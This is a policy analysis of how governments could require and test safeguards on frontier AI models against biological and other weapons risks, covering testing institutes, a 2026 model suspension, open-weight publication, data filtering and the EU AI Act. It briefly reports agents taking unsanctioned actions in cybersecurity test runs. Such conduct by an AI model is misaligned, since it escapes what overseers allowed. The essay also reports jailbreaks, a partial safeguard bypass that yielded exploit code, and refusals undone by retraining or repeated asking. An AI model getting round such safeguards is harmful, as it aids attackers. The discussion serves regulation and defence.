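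A better rule would require benchmarks and red-teaming for every frontier model, and strong safeguards for any model these quick tests could not clear. The slower trials could run at the same time, perhaps on one model from each generation. If a trial found a dangerous benefit, the regulator could assume the same of later models at least as capable. A trial that found little benefit could justify looser safeguards for that model, but not for more capable successors.

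### Who should run the tests

A developer knows its model best, already has the version without safeguards and can begin testing before training ends. But it loses money if a bad result delays the release. McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen's manipulated emissions tests and Merck's concealment of worrying data about its drug Vioxx. A developer can also bias a test without fraud, by ending its search for better prompts once the model scores below the threshold.

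A developer may also lack information that only a state has. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* argues that only governments can run national security evaluations, because these require access to very sensitive knowledge. That claim is too broad for biology, where companies and research groups have run informative tests. It is more persuasive for nuclear weapons, where a private tester may not know which details are secret.

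Paid outside evaluators can bring independence and specialist skill, but the developer that hires them usually decides what they see. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* points out that AI companies can limit these firms' access and do without their evaluations. An evaluator that fails a model may also lose the next contract. A law could weaken the incentive to pass models by having the regulator choose the evaluator while the developer pays. The evaluator would need secure premises, since a record of the dangerous questions a model answered well would help an attacker.

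A government institute does not depend on the developer's fees and can work with classified information. However, its government may want domestic companies to succeed, and secrecy makes the results hard for outsiders to check. The institute also has to recruit from a small group of people whom developers can pay more. The most workable arrangement is for the developer to run all the tests and an institute, or an evaluator it appoints, to repeat the most important ones on the unprotected model.

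### The British and American institutes

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before release, but only with the developers' cooperation. Kyle (2025), then the responsible minister, told a parliamentary committee that the institute's work covered the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons. Later that year, when asked about giving the institute statutory powers, Clark (2025) said in *AI Security Institute* that expert regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use. That approach does not suit weapons risks well, because a government needs to assess them before anyone uses the model.

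The government has since become less definite. In August 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended the voluntary system but did not rule out a law, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, wants a regulator that can compel developers to provide access and can set conditions for release. The institute believes AISI has excellent technical capacity but no connection to regulatory action, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026).

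The American equivalent is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models before and after release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind* says the centre had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with reduced or no safeguards, and the agreements allow tests in classified settings. The centre depends on these agreements for access, and a developer that has not signed one has no general federal duty to submit a model.

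The White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, added a second voluntary arrangement, under which developers may give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. But to decide whether a model is covered, officials test its ability to carry out cyberattacks, so a model that poses biological risks could fall outside the scheme. The order states that its testing section does not authorise mandatory licensing or advance approval of new models.

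Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that the White House finalised this framework in August. The White House had still not published the text on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

By October the government had renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The Associated Press reported in November that it had no permanent head, had stopped publishing its research and received $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget. Two former officials said its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some observers hope this will bring the centre more influence and money, while critics fear officials will soften its findings. Either way, other governments would find it harder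 to rely on the centre because they cannot read its results.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government withdrew a frontier model from the market without a settled procedure for doing so. The case concerned cyberattacks, but a government worried about biological weapons would face the same choices.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use on 9 June, and gave Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, only to selected partners. The company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that before the launch, the US government, AISI, private firms and Anthropic's staff spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak.

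The government then learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way past some of those safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. The Commerce Department responded on 12 June with the order on foreign nationals that led Anthropic to cut off every user.

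Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Reuters, which saw a copy, reported that the letter mentioned possible use by military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern. Both accounts can be true, because the letter could have named the feared users without explaining what the model would let them do.

The legal basis was equally improvised. The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company confidentially that it now needs an export licence. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the department cited a rule on military-intelligence users from particular countries, yet restricted nearly all foreign nationals. It also questions whether answering a prompt counts as exporting a model, because the user never receives the weights or code. S&P Global quotes the export-control official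 Jeffrey Kessler as saying such letters do not necessarily go through the interagency process used for licences. *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a congressional letter of 18 June from the Office of Rep. Liccardo, called the action a significant new use of export-control powers.

On 26 June the Commerce Department restored access to Mythos for a list of approved organisations but kept the restrictions on Fable, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports. On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. In a statement reproduced in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he cited an evaluation of the "diversion risks" that the models now presented. Fable became available again the next day.

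In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also stops more harmless coding requests. The company also reports that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If CAISI rated the old safeguards that highly, it is hard to see why a partial bypass justified a worldwide suspension. But this is the company's account of the government's findings, and officials may have had evidence they did not share.

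The two sides also relied on different measurements. The government reacted to a safeguard failure, while Anthropic replied with evidence about capability. It found that every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same exploit code. Both could be right about the facts, and the test results could not settle the dispute without a rule on whether a safeguard failure matters when other models can produce the same output.

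Anthropic had a commercial interest in a narrow rule, but it said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent statutory process based on technical facts. Such a law would have to specify what evidence justifies a suspension, who decides, how soon the developer sees the evidence, and when the order expires unless the regulator renews it.

### What should follow a failed test

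When a model crosses a capability threshold, the developer should have to add the safeguards that the threshold requires and then show that they work. Crossing a threshold is unlike failing a car crash test, because the knowledge that puts a model over it may also make the model valuable to vaccine researchers.

If testers defeat the safeguards, the response should depend on how serious the weakness is. Anthropic has proposed scoring a jailbreak on four things: how much it adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many kinds of task it works for, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could discover it. The company designed these scores for cyberattacks, but a regulator could adapt them. The score for added ability would need a fixed baseline, because Anthropic counts weaker AI models among the existing tools.

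If testing finds a narrow weakness, the developer could strengthen the safeguard and resubmit the model. The new test should include attacks the developer has not seen. Otherwise, the developer might block only the reported method and leave the model vulnerable to close variants.

Restricted release suits a model that is useful to specialists but whose safeguards are not strong enough for the public. The developer could offer it only to customers who have passed the trusted-access checks, as Anthropic did with Mythos, until the safeguards improve. This limits the number of possible attackers but does not prevent misuse by a dishonest insider at an approved institution.

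The regulator should refuse permission only where neither would be enough, such as when a model could guide a novice in making a new pandemic agent and testers can repeatedly bypass its safeguards. It should have to give reasons, hear an appeal within a fixed period and let the developer return with new evidence. Neither AISI nor CAISI has a general power to refuse a release on these grounds, so a state that relied on either would have to legislate to create one.

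The law also needs a rule for unclear results, which will be common if trials are small. It could follow Anthropic's approach to Claude Opus 4 and require stronger safeguards until the developer can rule out the danger.

Testing a model just before its public release may be too late, because the developer's employees may already have used it for months, often with fewer safeguards, and a thief could have taken the weights. The executive order does not require earlier tests. Voluntary practices that NIST and two security agencies published on 16 October 2026 call for a risk assessment before training runs, evaluations and deployments, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. But they deal mainly with AI agents that exceed their instructions, not with people who want weapons.

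A safeguards duty could require a developer to test a new model's capabilities before giving many employees access to it. The full test of public safeguards could wait until release, because the developer knows who its employees are and can log what they ask.

Testers also need safeguards. According to eWeek, AISI recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 cybersecurity test runs in July 2026 with agents based on Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI found no real-world harm, but a law that sends unprotected models to several institutes creates more places where an accident or theft could happen.

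### States without a testing institute

States with neither an institute nor a frontier developer would mainly have to decide whether companies may offer foreign models to people in their territory. They could do this by recognising another state's test results. A short statute could require a report from a recognised institute before a frontier model goes on sale, and name an official who can suspend sales if the report proves wrong.

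Recognition works only if officials can understand and compare the reports. The checklist by McCaslin and colleagues would help by requiring developers to describe the threat each test represents, how they scored the test, the exact version of the model, how they tried to get its best performance, the uncertainty in the results, and how the results compare with a human or other baseline. Developers would also have to report how much time their staff had to interpret the results before release and any notable disagreements among them. If publishing sensitive details would help attackers, an independent body such as an AI security institute would see them and confirm in the report that it had done so.

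The checklist assesses only how well a test is reported, so a developer could meet every criterion with a poor test. Even so, Gupta and colleagues note that the STREAM researchers found no model report that met them all.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) and the Chinese organisation Concordia AI have brought together experts from China, the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States who develop or run biological tests of AI models. The group plans to agree on shared terms and a minimum reporting baseline, and to work out when results from different settings are comparable. NTI warns that readers may mistake differences in testing methods for differences between models. The group's conventions will be voluntary, but a resolution could allow states to adopt them later.

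A state that recognises a test report from abroad would still have to check that the report covers the product sold in its own market. A developer may use different filters on another cloud platform, and safeguards tested in English may work less well in Swahili. The state could ask the developer to certify any differences and have a local university test a small sample in the national language. This would cost far less than repeating the capability tests, whose results should apply in every country because they measure the underlying model.

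Political obstacles may be greater than technical ones. China is unlikely to accept a secret American report on an American model, and the United States would probably distrust a secret Chinese report on a Chinese model. States could recognise several testing institutes, or require a second opinion from outside the developer's country. They would also need to stop developers from seeking out the most lenient tester. For example, they could require developers to disclose every test they have commissioned, and agree that every country where a model is sold must review it if a recognised institute reports an adverse finding.

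Relying on one foreign government also makes access to frontier AI less secure. The University of Oxford used the Fable suspension to illustrate how quickly a decision made outside the United Kingdom can cut off that access. A state should therefore recognise another country's evidence without automatically adopting its decision. If the United States suspended a model over a risk that the published results did not support, a health ministry elsewhere could conclude that its own researchers may keep using the model, although only the developer could keep the service running.

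## What can be required when model weights are published?

Anthropic could cut off every user of Claude Fable 5 because they all reached the model through a service. Nobody can cut off the users of an open-weight model, because they run their own copies. A safeguard therefore protects a published model only if it is part of the weights or takes effect before publication.

### What survives publication

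Classifiers and account monitoring run on the developer's servers, so they do not restrict someone who runs the model elsewhere. A developer could supply a classifier with the weights, but the user could delete it.

Customer verification has the same weakness. A developer could check everyone who asks for the weights, but one approved customer could post a copy online. A state could instead place the duty on companies that host open-weight models for paying customers. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* names Amazon, Microsoft, Together AI and Fireworks as possible hosts. These companies could screen requests and check customers much as a developer does.

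Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints. Large hosts may be a chokepoint for a safeguards duty too, though perhaps not for long. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match frontier performance within a year, so an attacker willing to wait may not need a host.

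Refusal training changes the weights, but a user can reverse it with further training. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) notes that attackers could consistently undo earlier defences against such retraining within several hundred training steps. Some users won't need to retrain the model. In the cyber tests in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, and the testers got past this by asking again a few times. SecureBio also found with BioTIER that many open-weight models refuse little to begin with.

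When a developer publishes a model's weights, the safeguards a state can still require are removing dangerous training data and testing the model before release. Publication does not undo either of these, although retraining can give the model the missing knowledge.

### How well data filtering holds up

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). They trained some on ordinary text and others on text filtered to remove documents on dual-use biology. The stricter of two filters removed any document containing at least two terms from a blocklist, about 8% of the main training set. The milder one used a small classifier to recheck some of the flagged documents. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

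The researchers used public questions on related but harmless biology to avoid testing dangerous knowledge directly. The filtered models did much worse on these than the unfiltered model, but about as well on unrelated subjects. The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on 305 million tokens (short pieces of text) from relevant scientific papers, in 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as long as models whose protections were added only after their original training. Retraining on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly broke those other protections but did not weaken the effect of the filtering.

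However, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that those 10,000 steps of retraining would cost about $50 in computing. The attacker would also need a suitable dataset and some skill in machine learning, which would stop many novices. But it takes only one skilled person to retrain the model and publish it for everyone else.

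Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at AISI, tested data filtering on protein language models, which learn from protein sequences instead of text. They trained models with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the data. Filtering out viral proteins made the models worse at predictions about those proteins and had little effect on predictions about others. The drop in performance on viral proteins was greater for larger models.

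Retraining on the missing proteins restored almost all of the lost performance. This took $47 to $79 of computing for the largest model, and would have cost roughly $15 for a model about a fifth of the size at the same prices. These figures exclude the cost of collecting data, but most protein data is already public. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that governments or developers may also need to control access to the models or the data. Controlling the data looks promising because their models learned little about a viral family unless they had trained on it.

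Other filtering methods may last longer. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) used medical text as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. In its largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, an attacker needed 13 times as much text to undo the removal of individual tokens as to undo a leading unlearning method. Removing whole documents, as O'Brien and colleagues did, was only 1.5 times as resistant as unlearning. A law that only required developers to "filter" could be met by either method.

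Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, trained models on filtered text and, between the ordinary training steps, added steps that made the models worse at predicting medical text. A model with 1 billion parameters then needed over 20 times as much retraining to recover as one protected by filtering alone. If the same factor applied to the $50 run, the cost would rise to about $1,000, which might deter a casual user but not a funded group. Nobody has shown that it would apply, and the models, the subject and the measure of recovery were all different.

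These models are also small. Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3 had 235 billion parameters in 2025, 34 times as many as the models in *Deep Ignorance*. The evidence conflicts on whether size helps. Maiwald and colleagues found that larger models needed more retraining relative to their original training, while Rathi and Radford found that they needed less.

Filtering also does little when the user supplies the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when given the relevant abstract. Circuit breaking, a second technique that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material, prevented this. But no defence in the study withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the abstract.

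O'Brien and colleagues reply that a model adds little if the user can already find the right passage. The novice study by Scale AI and SecureBio offers some support for this, because models gave no advantage on the one design task where everyone had the key paper. But a real project involves many papers, and a novice may need a model to explain how they fit together.

### How far open models are behind

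Filtering matters more if open-weight models are close to the frontier. Epoch AI found that between 1 January and 28 May 2026, the best open-weight model available was on average four months behind the best model of any kind. It counted an open-weight model as having caught up when the older leading model was no longer significantly better. If it had required a strictly higher score, the lag would have been six months.

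The true gap may be wider. Epoch AI points out that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, and that companies do not always release their best closed models. A post on the forum LessWrong, *How far behind are open models*, suggests that the gap is almost twice as large as public tests show. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI, objects that Epoch AI and CAISI test models in simple standard set-ups, without the coding software the models were trained to use.

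In July 2026, AISI measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, but only for cyberattacks. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched closed models released four months earlier. In longer simulated attacks, it matched a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI had found a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. In October 2026, Epoch AI put GLM-5.2's successor six to seven months behind on cyber tasks, so the gap may not have kept narrowing.

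Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 later overtook GLM-5.2 but remained well behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, which describes a joint test by AISI and CAISI. Kimi K3's safeguards did not block help with cyberattacks.

AISI cautions against applying its cyber results to other fields, and Epoch AI's index combines many subjects, so neither shows how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in biology. In OpenAI's 2025 test, gpt-oss-120b came close to the company's best closed model on practical biology questions, which suggests that the lag there can be short.

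Suppose the first hosted model able to give dangerous help appears in January, and the law ensures that every hosted model has effective safeguards. If open-weight models are four months behind, an attacker can get the same help from one in May without those safeguards. A duty that applied only to hosted models would have delayed the danger by four months.

AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders. Software companies can repair many flaws in four months, but a health ministry would struggle to develop and distribute a vaccine in that time, and a nine-month laboratory trial of the model would still be running.

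The protected period can be shorter than the average. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its stronger safeguards in May 2025. Two months later, Alibaba published a version of Qwen3 that scores 145.8 on Epoch AI's index, compared with 143.4 for Claude Opus 4. The difference is within the margin of error, and the scores are not specific to biology. Still, an attacker may not have had to wait long for an open-weight model of similar general ability.

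A duty that applied only to hosted models would still protect the newest models, and some attackers will use whichever service is most convenient. But it would also encourage developers to release weights, because they could then avoid the cost of classifiers and customer checks.

### The dispute over publication

AISI warns about open-weight models but also makes much of the case for them. Users can run them privately, adapt them to particular tasks and rely on a version that no company can change or withdraw. Some safety research needs direct access to the weights. The Fable suspension showed why it matters not to depend on a few companies, especially for laboratories outside the United States.

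The Manhattan Institute also argues that when several companies can host the same model, competition pushes the price towards the cost of computing. It wants American open-weight models to compete with Chinese ones, which developers increasingly choose first. Even Anthropic, a leading closed developer, accepts part of the case for openness. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that both companies oppose such bans.

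Clément Delangue of Hugging Face argues that openness helps defenders. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, he says the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. His company had used GLM-5.2 in its own defence. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, calls this overstated and says the industry should not open-source dangerous capabilities. He argues that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, while a hospital cannot.

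Delangue's argument is stronger for cyberattacks than for biological weapons. A defender who finds a software flaw can send a fix to millions of machines, but no one can distribute immunity to a virus that way. But the argument from independence applies equally to biology, because a laboratory could lose access to a hosted model during an outbreak.

Opponents of publishing model weights mainly point out that it cannot be reversed. AISI calls the resulting risk of misuse persistent and irreversible. James Zhang cites David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show a system to be dangerous but not safe. If a test result turns out to be wrong, a developer that hosts the model can add a filter, but one that has published the weights cannot undo the mistake.

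Supporters can reply that a demand for proof of safety would prevent almost any release. This objection is fair against a general ban, but weaker against a rule for models that have already shown dangerous abilities. Among researchers on filtering, O'Brien and colleagues published their models so that others could study them, while Maiwald and colleagues withheld their weights and retraining code to avoid helping attackers.

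Much of the dispute depends on whether developers can durably remove dangerous knowledge from an otherwise capable model. If they can, a rule against publishing dangerous models would do little harm to science. Otherwise, the rule would affect only a few models at first, but would cover most leading open-weight models as they improved.

### Four ways to write the rule

A state could apply the same duty to every developer, whether or not they publish their model's weights. If the law required specific techniques, a developer could comply by adding refusals that any capable user can remove. If it required safeguards that withstand a skilled attacker, it would in effect ban the publication of almost all dangerous models. The EU AI Act, by contrast, relaxes some documentation duties for open models, though not for the most capable ones.

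The second option is to require a higher standard of testing before release. Testers would remove the model's refusals, retrain it on data chosen by specialists and connect it to search tools and biology software, as an attacker could after publication. The law would have to give them a realistic budget. A limit of $100 would pay for only two retraining runs at about $50 each, and later attackers will have better methods, so the budget should allow a wide margin.

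The law must also specify which test result prevents publication. OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b after tests that, according to Zhang, led it to conclude that publication could add new biological risks.

Under staged release, a developer would first host the model, then give the weights to vetted institutions, and publish them only later. This gives defenders time and shows how people try to misuse the model, but it does not make the weights safer. Under a related proposal from the Manhattan Institute, laboratories would receive antitrust protection so that they could cooperate on security. In return, they would publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once those models had passed independent risk evaluations.

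A developer could also publish a less capable version of the model it hosts. Maiwald and colleagues describe methods that confine dangerous knowledge to a small part of the model during training, so that the developer can remove that part before release. Vetted users could use the full model on the developer's servers, while everyone else could download the reduced one. Testers would still have to check how easily retraining could restore the removed knowledge.

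The strictest option is to bar publication above a capability threshold. China has proposed similar export controls, which would restrict transfers abroad. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) reports that the draft's thresholds include 10²⁶ computing operations, two trillion parameters and a place among the world's top ten models. Access through an API would remain exempt. The draft's purpose is much broader than preventing CBRN weapons.

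Those thresholds would be a poor basis for requiring safeguards because none of them measures how dangerous a model is. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot AI used 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train the open-weight Kimi K2.5, about one-seventeenth of the proposed limit. A ranking always covers ten models, even if they are all safe, and stops covering a dangerous model once ten others rank above it. A ban on publishing a model's weights should instead depend on the model's tested ability to help with weapons.

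A US ban on publishing weights might also face a constitutional challenge. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but argues that any licensing system should include free-speech protections.

The best rule would combine the higher testing standard with a narrow ban on publishing weights. A developer could publish any model that stayed below the danger threshold after testers had tried to retrain it, but could offer only hosted access to any model that did not. Staged release would suit models close to the threshold. The rule would preserve most of the benefits of openness for as long as filtering or similar methods can keep capable models below the threshold.

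The rule would achieve little without China, where several of the leading open-weight developers are based. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that some Chinese companies have already become more cautious. Alibaba withheld the weights of its latest flagship Qwen model, while Tencent and Moonshot AI reduced their models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, expects models' biological abilities to reach a harmful level soon, but the reported precautions concern only cyberattacks.

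## Does the EU AI Act already impose these safeguards?

The EU AI Act is binding and covers both hosted and open-weight frontier models. It requires developers of the most capable models to assess and mitigate large-scale risks, which the European Commission takes to include help with CBRN weapons. But its articles on these models do not mention refusal training, classifiers or customer verification, which appear instead in a voluntary Code of Practice, mostly as examples. A developer can therefore comply without using any particular safeguard, as long as it can justify its choices to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

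### How a model comes under the systemic-risk rules

The Act places basic duties on developers of general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks, and stricter duties on developers of models with "systemic risk". Article 3 defines a systemic risk as one specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the model's reach or through harm to public health, security or other public interests, and it must be able to spread widely through products built on the model.

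Under Article 51, a model is presumed to have such capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A developer can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

Developers can usually tell before training whether they will cross the threshold. A common approximation is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token of training text. A model that uses all of its 200 billion parameters and trains on 30 trillion tokens needs about 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, well over the threshold.

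The threshold may soon cover too many models. In a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of part of the Code, the experts who led the drafting assumed that only 5 to 15 developers would have systemic-risk duties. But they cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold of 10²⁵ operations within a few years, and suggested that the Commission raise it or also consider models' capabilities.

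The training-compute threshold can also miss capable models. Epoch AI estimates that the open-weight Kimi K2.5 used a little over half the threshold, so the Commission would have to designate it based on its capabilities. Specialised biology tools are even harder to cover. RoseTTAFold used less than one 27,000th of the threshold and is not a general-purpose model.

### The four duties in Article 55

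Article 55(1) requires the developer of a systemic-risk model to:

- (a) evaluate the model with standardised, up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it behave dangerously;
- (b) assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, whether they come from the model's development, release or use;
- (c) keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, along with possible corrective measures;
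- (d) provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

Duty (a) comes close to requiring pre-deployment testing, and (d) covers the theft of model weights. Refusal training, classifiers and customer verification would fall under (b), which does not require any particular technique or set a refusal rate or a limit on acceptable risk. A developer could rely on filtered training data alone, or sell API access to customers it has never identified, if it could show that the remaining risk was low enough.

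Article 55 does not mention CBRN weapons either. They appear in the Act's preamble, which guides interpretation but imposes no duties. However, the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists CBRN incidents first among the large-scale harms that these developers must address.

### What the Code of Practice requires

The Commission published the Code in July 2025. Independent experts had drafted it over nine months, with comments from developers and civil society. Its Safety and Security chapter applies only to systemic-risk models.

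Signatories must assess CBRN risk for every such model. The Code's definition of that risk covers both models that make an attack significantly easier for malicious actors and models that could significantly increase the harm an attack causes. The second part matters because well-resourced groups may already be able to make a weapon but could make a more harmful one with a model's help.

For CBRN risk, each signatory must define measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. The signatory then sets out the safeguards it would need at each tier and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, with a safety margin in case tests are poor or safeguards fail. If the risk is not acceptable, the signatory must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

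Signatories must take these steps, but each company defines its own risk tiers and decides how much risk to accept. Two companies could therefore apply different safeguards to the same model and both comply with the Code, unless the AI Office rejected one company's reasoning.

The safeguards themselves must be "appropriate" and sufficiently robust against attacks such as jailbreaks and fine-tuning. The Code then gives eight examples, including:

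- filtering the training data;
- monitoring and filtering requests and answers;
- training the model to refuse certain requests;
- staging access, for instance by limiting the API to vetted users or withholding the weights at first.

A signatory need not use any of these. Even the example of data filtering refers to text that might teach a model undesirable behavior, not documents about weapons. In effect, the EU makes developers justify their safeguards instead of requiring a specific technique or a measured result.

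The Code sets no numerical threshold for "sufficiently robust", and it is already hard to tell who meets the standard. Google and xAI have both signed this chapter, but FAR.AI found universal jailbreaks for both companies' flagship models. Google could reply that Gemini 3.1 Pro needs less protection because the company rates it below its critical level for CBRN weapons. The AI Office would have to decide whether to accept that argument.

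The Code requires outside evaluation, with two exceptions. A developer can skip the evaluation if its new model is no more dangerous than one that already counts as safe under the Code, or if it searched early and found no qualified evaluator. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when judging the risk. Evaluators must be financially independent of the developer and have suitable access to a version of the model with as few safeguards as possible. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, but 20 days is far too short for a laboratory trial with novices.

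ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, has described outside testing as an obligation under the Act itself. Her description goes further than Article 55, which requires evaluation but does not specify who must do it. A developer that has not signed the Code could argue that evaluation by its own staff is enough.

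The Code partly addresses the danger that a legal minimum will hold back the best developers. It requires evaluations to be at least "state of the art", which it defines as going beyond accepted best practice, so the standard rises as methods improve. The rule for safeguards is looser, because they need only be "appropriate", which can mean ordinary best practice.

The Code is more specific about the theft of weights. It requires developers to protect them against non-state attackers comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. This requirement no longer applies once a model is less capable than one whose weights are public. The exemption is reasonable if a thief would gain nothing beyond what anyone can already download. But a company might compare only general ability when its model is still better than the public one at biology, so the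 exemption would be safer if it required a comparison in each dangerous field.

### Signatories and the rest

Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the Code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

Meta's refusal to sign the Code does not exempt it from Article 55. A non-signatory must show the Commission that it meets the same duties by other adequate means. Meta could use a different risk method or reporting format, but it would need evidence that the alternative works. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* notes that the Code also informs how the Commission assesses these alternatives, so the Code is likely to influence Meta's compliance too.

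Developers have more time to bring older models into compliance. The deadline for models released before 2 August 2025 is 2 August 2027, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). This includes Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025.

### One model from evaluation to market

Suppose a Canadian developer that has signed the safety chapter plans to train the model from the earlier calculation and sell API access in the EU in November. When it approves the training plan in January, it knows that the model will pass 10²⁵ operations. It must therefore notify the Commission within two weeks, long before there is a finished model to test.

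Under the Code, the company must next approve a Safety and Security Framework within four weeks of the notification and at least two weeks before release. It then has five business days to give the AI Office an unredacted copy. In the framework, the company defines a tier for models that could substantially help a novice make a known biological weapon. For models in that tier, it promises to use classifiers and to limit advanced biology help to vetted laboratories.

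In June, the model scores unexpectedly high on a quick automated test of virology troubleshooting during training. The company must look more closely, but the Code does not require it to send the AI Office a separate report on the result. In August, the company's own specialists and an outside evaluator test the model without safeguards and conclude that it has reached the tier. The company cannot release the model as planned. It adds the promised safeguards, and the evaluators try to bypass them. After a second full assessment, the company judges the remaining risk acceptable.

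The company must give the AI Office the third document, the Safety and Security Model Report, by the day of release. In it, the company explains why the risk is acceptable and what would make that conclusion wrong. The report includes the biology results, at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation, a comparison of the risk with and without safeguards, and any available report from the outside evaluator. If publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risk, the company must publish a summary without the sensitive details.

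If the AI Office believes that a company is acting in good faith, it can accept an interim report when the company releases a model and the full report up to 15 business days later. The company does not need the Office's approval to launch, so the public may have been using the model for three weeks before an official reads that it crossed a biological threshold.

The following March, a researcher finds a universal jailbreak. This undermines the company's argument that the risk is acceptable, so the company must update the Model Report within a "reasonable" time and share the update within five business days of approving it. But if nobody has used the jailbreak to cause harm, it is not a serious incident and the fixed deadlines for incident reports do not apply.

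If someone had used the model in an attack that killed a person, the company would have had to send an initial incident report within 10 days of learning that the model was involved. The limit is 15 days for serious harm to health. A final report is due within 60 days of resolving the incident. These deadlines suit accidents better than weapons, because a regulator needs to hear about a failed safeguard before anyone exploits it. The Code could be improved by adding a short deadline for reporting any universal jailbreak that gets a model to give dangerous biological help.

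Even without a jailbreak, the company would normally have to update the Model Report every six months while the model remained among its most capable.

### GovAI's criticisms

In October 2026, GovAI published nine recommendations on how developers should handle biological risk under the Act. GovAI's main complaint is that developers have too much discretion over how they test for and report this risk.

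GovAI first objects that officials cannot easily compare the results, because developers use different methods, baselines and reporting formats. The Canadian company might report how much its model improves novices' scores compared with internet search, while a competitor reports the improvement compared with last year's models. The competitor's figure could be lower even if its model were more dangerous. GovAI wants developers to report these improvements in a standard format and to link each capability threshold to a specific response.

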